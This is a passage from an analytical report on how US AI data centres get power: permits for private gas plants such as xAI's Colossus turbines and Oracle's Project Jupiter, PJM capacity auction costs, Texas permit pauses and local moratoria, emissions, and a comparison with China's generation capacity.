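Holbrook and colleagues use an example rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 250 MW plant would emit 241 tons, and a 259 MW plant would reach the limit. A plant the size of Frontier's would emit about 2,500 tons, ten times the limit.

Developers can stay below the threshold for full review by accepting a legal cap on how much the plant runs or how much fuel it burns. If they later want the cap lifted, they have to go through the full review as if the plant were new. Some projects also stay below the threshold by using fuel cells. In Texas, one developer paid a $900 fee and received a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells in 26 days. Such a permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant, because the state doesn't require the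 developer to have a customer, a gas contract or financing.

Texas data centres held permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants in November 2026, but only about 3 GW was operating or under construction, according to Cleanview. Ohio's siting board approved two off-grid plants in one meeting that month, raising the state's permitted total from 1.3 to 3.5 GW, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. One of the two still needed an air permit and pipeline approval.

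Some companies build before they have all the permits they need. Construction of Anthropic's data centre campus is well under way, but Nexus has a permit for only 24 engines totalling about 490 MW, less than a third of what the campus will need. Nexus has also applied to install up to 5.2 GW of turbines, and Cleanview doesn't expect a decision before the Texas governor leaves office in January 2027.

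### Colossus and the Mississippi state line

xAI avoided the long wait by using mobile machines. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, it began to truck in gas generators in June 2024 and was running its first chips by early September. One of its main models, GE Vernova's TM2500, is a 35 MW turbine on a trailer, and GE says it can install one in 14 days. By May 2026 Cleanview's satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines at Colossus 1 and 2. They had a combined capacity of about 1.5 GW, three-quarters of all the private capacity then running in the country.

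Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former Duke Energy power station across the border in Southaven, and xAI put the turbines there. This made Mississippi responsible for the air permit, whereas Shelby County, Tennessee, had handled the permit for Colossus 1.

Mississippi treated the trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

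The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI for running the Mississippi turbines unlawfully. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay in one place for less than a year, but Holbrook and colleagues write that the exemption applies only to piston engines. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that all but the smallest turbines must meet a federal emission standard. The case, which is separate from the decision on the permanent permit, was still in court in September. If xAI loses, it might face penalties for the months it ran the turbines without a permit, and other developers could no longer count on mobile turbines for a quick start.

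Musk's company has since used the same approach near Brownsville, Texas, where it began installing 35 mobile turbines, totaling about 750 MW, before the state issued its permit in November 2026. The company plans to replace them with eight large permanent turbines.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a 1.3 GW campus for OpenAI, had more trouble with permits and fuel than any other large private plant. On 17 November 2025 the developers applied to build two separate gas plants, each with emissions just under 250 tons. The western plant alone was to have 54 turbines and about 1.7 GW of capacity. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year at full output, so the developers offered to cap its emissions at 248.9 tons, which would have limited the plant to about half its full output.

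New Mexico's Environment Department decided that it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department said it intended to approve the plants. It then received 7,155 public comments, and its head agreed to a public hearing. On 27 April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and said they would use fuel cells instead.

The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the turbines. For a 2.45 GW plant, that is about a sixtieth of the rate in the example above. They would still release 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, according to D’Ammassa's *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (2026).

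The new application also needed a hearing. The state scheduled it for 19 October, then moved it up to 14 September (Bowling, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*, 2026), and environmental lawyers complained that the state was rushing. On 23 August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the proceeding while it considered legal challenges. On 17 September the judges voted unanimously to let it continue (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). They also rejected both challenges (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026).

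That left about two months before 23 November, the department's deadline to decide. Department staff noticed that some estimates of the plant's pollution had doubled in the latest modelling (Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions*, 2026). By the end of October the timetable looked unrealistic, but neither the department nor the hearing officer would take responsibility for changing it (Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*, 2026).

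In early November, the state and the developers jointly asked for a later hearing. It was the first time the developers had wanted a delay, Gentin wrote in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), and finished buildings on the campus had no power. On 18 November, KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026) quoted Oracle as saying the permit was still under review. At the end of the month, a week after the original deadline, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems*, still described Oracle as planning to install the fuel cells.

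Even with a permit, the plant would have no fuel yet. Its pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026, but the state twice refused the route, according to Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). The pipeline company now promises to open it on 1 February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues doubt that date, because federal regulators would have to approve the line faster than they approved any of 33 comparable projects. The group expects the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

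### Pipelines, machines and workers

Pipelines are much easier to build inside Texas, where a developer deals mainly with one state agency. Trailblazer Infrastructure, which is developing a site at Sweetwater, has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles of pipe, very little beside the cost of a plant. However, a company that builds a private line can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal can mean a detour. Lines that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, for the utility plants that will power Meta's campus there, is due to open 19 months after its owner applied.

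A nearby pipeline also doesn't guarantee enough gas. Nexus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW at Anthropic's campus, a little under half of the planned plant's capacity.

The queue for large turbines already runs past 2030, and competition for places in it is growing. American gas capacity planned or under construction doubled between January and July 2026, mainly because of data centres, according to Heatmap News' *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026), which cites the research group Global Energy Monitor. Some buyers in the queue are speculators who ordered turbines without a site for them.

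Data centre developers have responded by finding new suppliers. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. After buying every turbine it could get, Crusoe ordered 29 more for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a passenger aircraft developer that had never sold a power plant. Boom plans to deliver the first ones in 2027. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the engines for Frontier, plans to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

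Fuel cells may run short as well. In mid-2026 Bloom Energy was making them at a rate of about 1 GW a year and planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of the year. Oracle wants up to 2.45 GW for Project Jupiter, and SpaceX asked Texas in November for permission to install 4.3 GW near Brownsville. Those two projects alone would take more than three years of Bloom's output at the higher rate.

A plant with all its generators still needs transformers and switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that connect and protect its circuits. Data centre buildings use much of the same equipment, so they compete for it with their own campus's power plant. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger obstacle than the generators.

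The same competition applies to workers. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians work about 30% of the hours on a site, and a private plant can need a fifth to a quarter of the workers on a gigawatt campus at the busiest time. Combined-cycle plants also need boilermakers, and the country has only about 10,200. Gas engines don't need boilermakers but do need many electricians. Builders can cut licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85% by assembling much of the electrical equipment in a factory.

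### Who owns the plants?

The claim that technology companies can build their own power plants is literally true of only two of the seven companies below. The table combines figures from Cleanview and from Holbrook and colleagues.

| Company | Own plants | Plants that partners build or run for it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | 1.5 GW running at Colossus, some of it leased; about 0.75 GW of mobile turbines near Brownsville, with 4.3 GW of fuel cells requested there | |
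| Amazon | 7.65 GW planned in Pecos County, Texas | 0.07 GW of fuel cells in Ohio, through a utility |
| Microsoft | | 2.67 GW from Chevron; more than 2 GW at sites it leases from Crusoe and others |
| Google | | 0.93 GW of turbines at a Crusoe campus in Texas; 0.9 GW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of turbines in Wyoming |
| Meta | | 0.75 GW from Williams in Ohio, with another 0.5 GW awaiting approval; 0.37 GW from Enchanted Rock in El Paso |
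| OpenAI | | 2.58 GW at Frontier, 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter, 0.36 GW running at Abilene |
| Anthropic | | 1.6 GW at the Nexus campus; 0.3 to 0.5 GW from Enchanted Rock |

These commitments vary widely in strength. Microsoft signed a 20-year contract with Chevron in June 2026, but Chevron's plant had no air permit, and state commissioners will vote on the permit on 16 December. Google has confirmed that it is working with Crusoe in Texas, but as of mid-2026 it had not publicly agreed to buy the gas plant's output. Customers can also change. Microsoft was expected to use the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which would initially run on 2 GW of Caterpillar engines, but by November Cleanview listed Anthropic as the customer for a 720 MW building there.

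Amazon's plant would be the largest gas power station ever built in the United States. Amazon bought the site, GW Ranch, after the previous developer obtained the permit, as Thomas reported in *Scoop* (2026). The plant would start without a grid connection, which Amazon intends to add later.

The AI laboratories are usually the companies least directly involved with the power plants. At Frontier, OpenAI gets power without having to learn to operate a plant, but a delay at Oracle, Vantage or VoltaGrid can delay OpenAI too.

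### How much by 2028 and 2030?

In June Thomas projected 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects were late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant finished on time. Neither figure looks likely now. Nearly 4 GW was already running in October, and the plants then under construction would bring the total to about 8 GW. The 13 GW figure includes 5 GW from Frontier and Project Jupiter, and estimates by Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis suggest that neither project will be complete before 2028.

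The table builds on those corrections and counts the nameplate capacity of all private generators at American data centres, including any that later connect to the grid.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2027 | 8 GW | 9 GW | 11 GW |
| Added each year after that | 4 GW | 8 GW | 15 GW |
| Running at the end of 2028 | 12 GW | 17 GW | 26 GW |
| Running at the end of 2030 | 20 GW | 33 GW | 56 GW |

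In the slow case, developers keep finishing about as much capacity each year as they had under construction in October 2026. In the fast case, three-quarters of the 75 GW of orders reported by SemiAnalysis become working plants by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues expect even faster growth, with private capacity more than doubling each year for several years. Engine and fuel cell makers may be able to support the fast case, but limits on permits, pipelines and electricians make the middle case more plausible. All three cases assume that demand for AI computing holds up and that no large state stops issuing permits for long.

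Some of this capacity would be spare. If plants have 40% more capacity than they need, the low end of what RaboResearch considers standard, the middle case gives about 24 GW of usable power in 2030. That is about a quarter to a half of the 50 to 100 GW that American AI might need by then, so under most forecasts the grid would still have to supply a large share.

For a single training run, the size of the biggest sites matters more than total capacity. With the same allowance for spares, GW Ranch could supply about 5.5 GW, within EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run of 2030. It is probably the only private plant with a confirmed user that could power such a run alone, and in August 2026 workers had only begun to clear the land.

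## Could electricity bills and local opposition stop the building?

Every large site needs approval from officials who answer to voters, and voters increasingly blame data centres for their electricity bills. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from PJM, where an independent monitor calculates what the capacity auctions would have cost without data centres.

### How an auction raises everyone's bill

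PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and invites power plant owners to offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays every accepted plant the highest price it accepted. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

When supply is tight, a little extra demand can cost everyone a lot. Suppose owners offer 99 GW at $50 per megawatt per day or less, and the next offer is $300. Every owner is paid the highest accepted price, so a region that needs 99 GW pays about $5 million a day, but one that needs 100 GW pays $30 million.

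Something similar happened in PJM. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility board. The other columns are derived from the monitor's estimates.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Share of cost due to data centres | Extra capacity bought because of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | – | – |
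| 2025–26 | $269.92 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | 38% | – |

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the last four auctions' $63.6 billion total to data centres. The falling share in the table is misleading because PJM has capped the price since the 2026–27 auction. Without the cap, data centres would have made each of the next two auctions almost four times as expensive.

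For a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak, the capacity charge would be about $2.60 a month at the 2024–25 price and $30 at the latest price. Data centres would account for about $11 of the $30. Actual bills depend on the utility's contracts and any state credits. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that when capacity prices first jumped in June 2025, New Jersey's utility board called them the main driver of bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. Maryland's consumer advocate expected much smaller changes for 2026–27, with monthly bills rising $2.50 for customers of one large utility and falling $3.36, after credits, for customers of another.

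The auction totals also overstate what customers pay. PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026) explains that some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price.

Customers have received little new supply for the money. Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought in July 2026 came from new plants and upgrades, so nearly all the payments went to existing plants. Lahvis and colleagues argue that a high price for a single year can't persuade investors to build, because investors face long waits for turbines and don't know how many data centres will be built.

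### Can data centres lower bills?

Data centres can also raise bills through the cost of the network. A utility adds up the yearly cost of its lines and substations and divides it among its customers. If it builds a line for a data centre that opens late or never, the other customers pay for it.

The same fixed costs are also the best argument that data centres can lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility's network costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of network cost. A data centre that buys another 5 TWh and needs no new equipment cuts this to 6.7 cents. If it does need upgrades, other customers still gain as long as those cost less than $500 million a year.

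Carter and colleagues tested whether new loads spread the power system's costs across the whole country. In their higher-demand case, the cost of running the system in 2035 is 13% to 15% above their baseline, but average rates stay flat because customers buy more electricity. Commercial rates, which data centres pay, fall by about 3%, while household rates rise by about 2%. So new loads do spread the costs, but households end up slightly worse off unless regulators make data centres pay more.

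That result is for 2035, when developers will have had time to build plants. PJM's customers are paying for a shortage now. Large loads are most likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, which PJM lacks.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection, and to approve no more until they had finished. Companies had to disclose their owners, finances, tax incentives, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Requests for connections had reached 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% came from data centres.

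ERCOT stopped allowing data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. It also postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of how much power the network can deliver to each large project. Most developers had just put up $50,000 per megawatt in security to enter that study, or $50 million for a 1 GW site, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that the order might not cover sites that run entirely on their own generation, or projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT. The law firm writing on Mondaq advised clients in a hurry to consider starting without an ERCOT connection.

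Abbott narrowed that gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that private gas plants need. Two campaign groups reported that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026). Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits.

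On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Less than two weeks later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. The agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, and its first data centre permit appears to have gone to SpaceX's $24 billion project at Starbase.

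The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force at the end of November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT has to file its audit reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December. In September ERCOT had sorted the projects provisionally:

| Group | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest priority ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
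| To be studied in Batch Zero ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Left out of Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The last group held about three-fifths of the capacity. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, had said in June that much of the load in the queue would never come to Texas. But even the 204 projects in the top group have waited since August.

### Moratoria and lawsuits

Local governments have also imposed moratoria, or temporary bans, on new data centres. In May 2026 Hill County imposed one for up to a year, apparently the first Texas county to do so. RCM Hill, which had spent more than 16 months planning a 1,235 MW data centre there, sued for $100 million, according to KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*.

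The company argued that Texas counties have only the powers state law gives them, and that no law lets them ban data centres. It also claimed that the ban made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless, which would entitle it to compensation under the Constitution (National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026)). The county repealed the ban two weeks after adopting it and gave developers a checklist of requirements instead. The county's chief official still called the ban a success, because some of the less desirable projects had left in the meantime, according to FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit*.

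Texas cities can use zoning to refuse a project, but counties usually can't. This matters because almost half of the data centres planned in the state would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

Developers elsewhere have had less success. In October a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about which property right it was defending (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The company may sue again. In Gibraltar, Michigan, the developers of a 100 MW project on an old steelworks site sued the city in August after it passed a moratorium (Allnutt 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

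Some officials have changed their minds after a project was well advanced. Supervisors in Imperial County, California, approved a land plan in April for what would be the state's largest data centre, then declared a 45-day moratorium after months of protest (WTOP News' *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center* (2026)). A company in DeKalb County, Georgia, is suing for $30 million, alleging that the county misled it for several years before stopping its project (WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026)). Reversals like these make lending riskier. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that opposition could weaken the credit quality of data centre projects, and noted that developers had already cancelled some major ones.

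### Who should pay?

On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, said companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's present rules. A data centre that pays its full share of the capacity cost still raises the price everyone else pays in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, and PJM to hold separate auctions for those that can't.

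PJM proposed a one-time purchase of up to 6.8 GW from new plants, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day. On 29 September FERC suspended the plan until 28 February 2027, mainly because PJM had not shown that it would divide the cost fairly (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026). The Energy Department supported FERC, arguing that the companies behind large loads, not households, must pay for the generation those loads need (Howland, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*, 2026).

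The purchase then shrank. By early November utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Some of the load they removed from the forecasts may never have been real. Utilities also had a reason to lower their forecasts, because FERC had suggested dividing the cost according to expected growth.

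FERC's rules for very large loads are mostly unfinished. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear terms for data centres built beside power plants. These terms would let a data centre pay for a limited amount of grid service if it agrees not to draw more. In June 2026 FERC told all the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose new ones (National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026)).

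In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power first to large loads that bring no new generation, saying the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November, PJM filed another proposal, under which it would study new loads and new plants together in 12 months. Applications would open in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

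States have moved faster. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large electricity customers to prove that they control their site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency, and disclose duplicate connection requests elsewhere in the state. State utility commission staff have drafted a standard contract that would add a minimum bill based on the power a customer reserves, so a half-empty data centre would still pay for the lines built for it. Virginia now requires data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure dedicated to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

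Federal policy also favours some energy sources over others. The budget law of July 2025 ends tax credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Batteries and nuclear plants keep theirs for longer. The Energy Department has ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. Carter and colleagues also mention that the Trump administration has tried to slow wind and solar development.

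### Private gas and its emissions

Most of these measures make private generation more attractive. A company that builds its own plant can keep its pledge, avoid paying for some grid upgrades, and stay out of ERCOT's queue. With solar and wind losing federal support, that plant will usually burn gas. Developers had announced most of their private plants before Abbott's first order, so politics is not the main cause.

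Gulf News reports that the 97 GW of planned private plants would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 46 million petrol cars, even with "very conservative assumptions". Actual emissions will depend on how many plants developers build, how efficient the plants are, and how much they run.

A gas engine emits about 0.45 tons per MWh, so 97 GW running constantly would emit roughly 380 million tons. The estimate of 200 million tons therefore implies that the plants produce about half of their maximum output. That is plausible, because private plants carry many spare generators, or a little low, because data centres run day and night.

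The assumption that developers build all 97 GW is much less plausible. In the middle case of the earlier forecast, 33 GW is running in 2030, and the same method gives about 70 million tons of greenhouse gases, or 5% of the 1,389 million tons that the American power sector emitted in 2024.

The net increase would be even smaller, because without the private engines, existing gas and coal plants would run more and cause emissions themselves. A coal plant emits about twice as much carbon dioxide per MWh as a gas engine. But private engines would raise emissions if they replaced efficient combined-cycle plants or new solar farms.

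Private plants can also shift local opposition from electricity bills to air pollution. Neighbours may object to the nitrogen oxides and fine particles from hundreds of engines, as they did at Project Jupiter.

### How much capacity has this stopped?

So far, politics has delayed a great deal of capacity and moved some of it elsewhere, but officials have cancelled little that was close to completion.

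| Where | Capacity affected | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's highest-priority group | 66.4 GW | Waiting since August for grid approvals to resume |
| ERCOT projects left out of Batch Zero | 302.2 GW | No place in the first study, and many were probably speculative |
| RCM Hill, Hill County | 1.2 GW | County has repealed its ban |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | 0.1 GW | Developers sued over the city's ban |

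The two local projects together equal about 2% of the 58 GW of American data centres that Cleanview counted under construction in November. Many other towns have objected to data centres, so 2% is not an estimate of the national effect. The Texas delay is much larger, but it mainly affects sites that still need a grid connection. Work continued elsewhere in the state, including at Abilene, where Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November. Kern concluded that the Texas projects being built have their own power and a customer.

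Hinojosa's promised moratorium could do more damage. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and the legislature's regular session lasts until the end of May, so a pause that waits for new laws could easily last more than four months. Texas has more than 40 GW, about two-fifths, of the country's announced private generation. If she also stops air permits, self-powered sites will lose the advantage they had in August. OpenAI's Frontier campus and Amazon's GW Ranch already have their air permits, so projects due to open later in the decade are the most exposed.

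## How large is China's electricity advantage?

Chinese power plants generated about 10,600 TWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as American plants. That total comes from the China Electricity Council, an official industry body whose annual report is translated in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局, 2026) reports a lower figure of 9,716 TWh because it counts only larger producers and leaves out many small solar installations. Musk suggested that China could reach three times American output in 2026, but that was too high. The council expects Chinese demand to grow by 5% to 6% that year, which would bring the ratio to about 2.5.

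China's lead is larger in capacity than in output. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to National Energy Administration (NEA) figures reported by The Business Times, and ended the year with 3,890 GW, three times the American total. But its plants produced about 31% of their maximum output, against 40% in the United States. Wind and solar make up 47.3% of China's capacity and 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Plants ran for an average of 466 hours in the first two months of 2026, 39 fewer than a year earlier, according to gmt8press' *The National Energy Administration released the national electricity statistics for January-February 2026* (2026).

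### What the new plants can produce

China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The council's figures imply that coal and gas capacity grew by about 94 GW, and hydropower, nuclear and biomass by about 15 GW.

The table converts these additions into the energy they could produce in a year and the firm capacity they provide. For China, it uses capacity factors of 13% for solar, 22% for wind and 47% for everything else. The solar and wind factors together reproduce the country's actual wind and solar output in 2025. For the United States, it uses national average capacity factors. It applies PJM's firm capacity ratings to both countries, with 80% for China's other plants. The American wind figure is the 2025 total minus solar, batteries and gas.

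| Added in 2025 | China: capacity | China: energy a year | China: firm | US: capacity | US: energy a year | US: firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 360 TWh | 41 GW | 27 GW | 52 TWh | 4 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 230 TWh | 41 GW | 7 GW | 22 TWh | 2 GW |
| Coal, gas, hydropower, nuclear | 109 GW | 450 TWh | 87 GW | 4 GW | 12 TWh | 3 GW |
| Total | 543 GW | 1,040 TWh | 169 GW | 38 GW | 86 TWh | 9 GW |

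The table leaves out batteries because China's official total excludes them, while the American total of 53 GW includes 15 GW of them. China added another 62 GW of batteries and similar storage in 2025.

China added about 14 times as much nameplate capacity as the United States and about 12 times as much potential energy. Solar inflates the Chinese total, but China's lead in new firm capacity was even larger, about 19 to 1, because it still builds coal plants while American developers built little besides solar and batteries.

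However, PJM's ratings are probably too generous to Chinese wind and solar. Chinese planners want wind farms to provide firm capacity of at least 11% of their nameplate by 2030 and solar farms 6%, even counting on-site batteries (Patel and Liu, 2026, *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?*). At those rates, the 2025 additions provide about 119 GW of firm capacity. For 2026, the council forecast more than 400 GW of new capacity but only about 100 GW of effective capacity (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to gain barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, which makes the Chinese lead about seven to one.

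The new coal plants also won't produce all the energy in the table unless there is demand for it. Output from coal and gas fell by about 60 TWh in 2025, although their capacity grew, because output from wind, solar and other sources rose by more than total generation did. China now builds coal plants mostly to meet peak demand, and they could run for many more hours if data centres needed the energy.

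### The plan to 2030

*China Unveils Roadmap for New Power System by 2030* (Guo, 2026) reports that the NEA and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, issued a five-year plan for the power system on 3 August 2026. The plan, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, would raise total capacity from 3,890 GW in 2025 to 5,400 GW in 2030, the source of the often-quoted figure of 1,500 GW of new capacity.

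The official plan implies adding about 300 GW a year, well below the record 543 GW added in 2025. But China has tended to exceed its wind and solar targets, and it reached its 2030 goal of 1,200 GW six years early. BloombergNEF, a research firm, projects that China will add more than 3,400 GW over five years, more than twice the official plan. That would require 680 GW a year, yet the council expects fewer additions in 2026 than in 2025. Patel and Liu also quote an analyst who thinks the returns on small solar projects have fallen sharply. The total will probably be between the official plan and BloombergNEF's projection.

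Renewable capacity accounts for about 1,160 GW of the planned increase and nuclear for perhaps 50 GW. This appears to leave about 300 GW for coal and gas, although the plan sets no target for either. The plan aims to increase batteries and other new storage from 136 GW to 300 GW, which would move some midday solar power into the evening.

China's government expects wind and solar to generate 4,000 TWh in 2030, up from 2,300 TWh, and to supply 30% of the country's electricity. Those targets imply total generation of about 13,300 TWh in 2030, or 2,700 TWh more than in 2025. The increase would equal about three-fifths of current American generation.

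### Does China have twice the capacity it needs?

David Fishman, a Shanghai-based consultant at The Lantau Group, told Fortune in August 2025 that China's nationwide reserve margin had never fallen below 80% to 100%, compared with about 15% for American regional grids. According to the article, this means China has at least twice the capacity it needs.

The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. American grid operators calculate their margins from firm capacity, but China's margin could be near 80% only if it were calculated from nameplate capacity. Demand on China's grid peaked at 1,508 GW in summer 2025, compared with the American record of 759 GW (see table).

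| Capacity above the record peak | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All plants at nameplate capacity | 158% | 69% |
| Without wind and solar | 36% | 29% |
| Firm capacity | under 10%, by an official ratio | up to 19% |

By nameplate capacity, China's margin is now far above Fishman's range, which probably describes earlier years, when the country had much less solar. The last row relies on the power system plan, which puts the "adequacy" ratio of the national electricity supply below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of above 1.1 for 2030. The plan gives no formula for the ratio. If the ratio already excludes some reserves for breakdowns, China's true margin is wider than 10%, but it still isn't close to 80%, because a government with twice the firm capacity it needed would have no reason to set such a target.

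China also had serious power cuts during a period that Fishman's claim covers. Analysts at the broker Cinda Securities wrote in 2023 that it had repeated shortages and rationing in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 coal became so expensive that many generators lost money at the prices the state allowed, so they cut their output. In 2022 a drought emptied reservoirs in Sichuan, which depends on hydropower, and officials ordered factories there to close. In both years the power stations existed but lacked water or affordable coal.

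Supply has held up better since then. The grid met record demand in 2025 without shortages on that scale, helped by new plants, transfers between provinces and some demand management. The council predicted that supply in parts of the south-west, centre and east would be tight in summer 2026, and that transfers would cover nearly all of the shortfall. The rating agency Lianhe (联合资信, 2026) described the year's outlook as a "tight balance". Chinese customers lost power for an average of 6.04 hours in 2025, almost the same as Americans.

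### Goldman Sachs and the world's data centres

In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts wrote that China would probably have spare capacity in 2030 of more than three times the demand of all the world's data centres. The Business Times, which reported the note, didn't say how the bank defined "spare". Goldman also published a figure of about 400 GW, which helps explain the claim. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that the world's data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW, and 400 GW is 3.7 times that.

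Whether 400 GW would be spare depends on peak demand. If the peak grows by about 100 GW a year, as the council expected for 2026, it will reach about 2,000 GW in 2030. Spare capacity of 400 GW would then be 20% of the peak, the same as PJM's target margin. China would have a comfortable reserve but couldn't safely commit all of it to new customers. If Goldman meant 400 GW on top of a normal reserve, firm capacity would have to be about 40% above the peak, and nothing in the official plan suggests that.

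China has a much clearer surplus of energy outside peak hours. Its coal and gas plants ran at about 48% of capacity in 2025. Running them at 60% would produce roughly another 1,570 TWh a year, enough to supply a constant load of about 180 GW, but it would burn much more coal and emit much more carbon dioxide.

China also wastes wind and solar power that the grid can't use when the plants produce it. Operators are cutting more of this output, especially in the north and north-west, where there are too few power lines and customers. The new plan aims to use about 90% of the available output nationwide and allows some regions to use as little as 85%. If China uses the 4,000 TWh of wind and solar power it plans to in 2030, and that is 90% of the available output, it will waste about 440 TWh. Data centres could use some of that, but much of it will come at midday in remote provinces, so they would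 need another supply at night.

### How much of this do data centres need?

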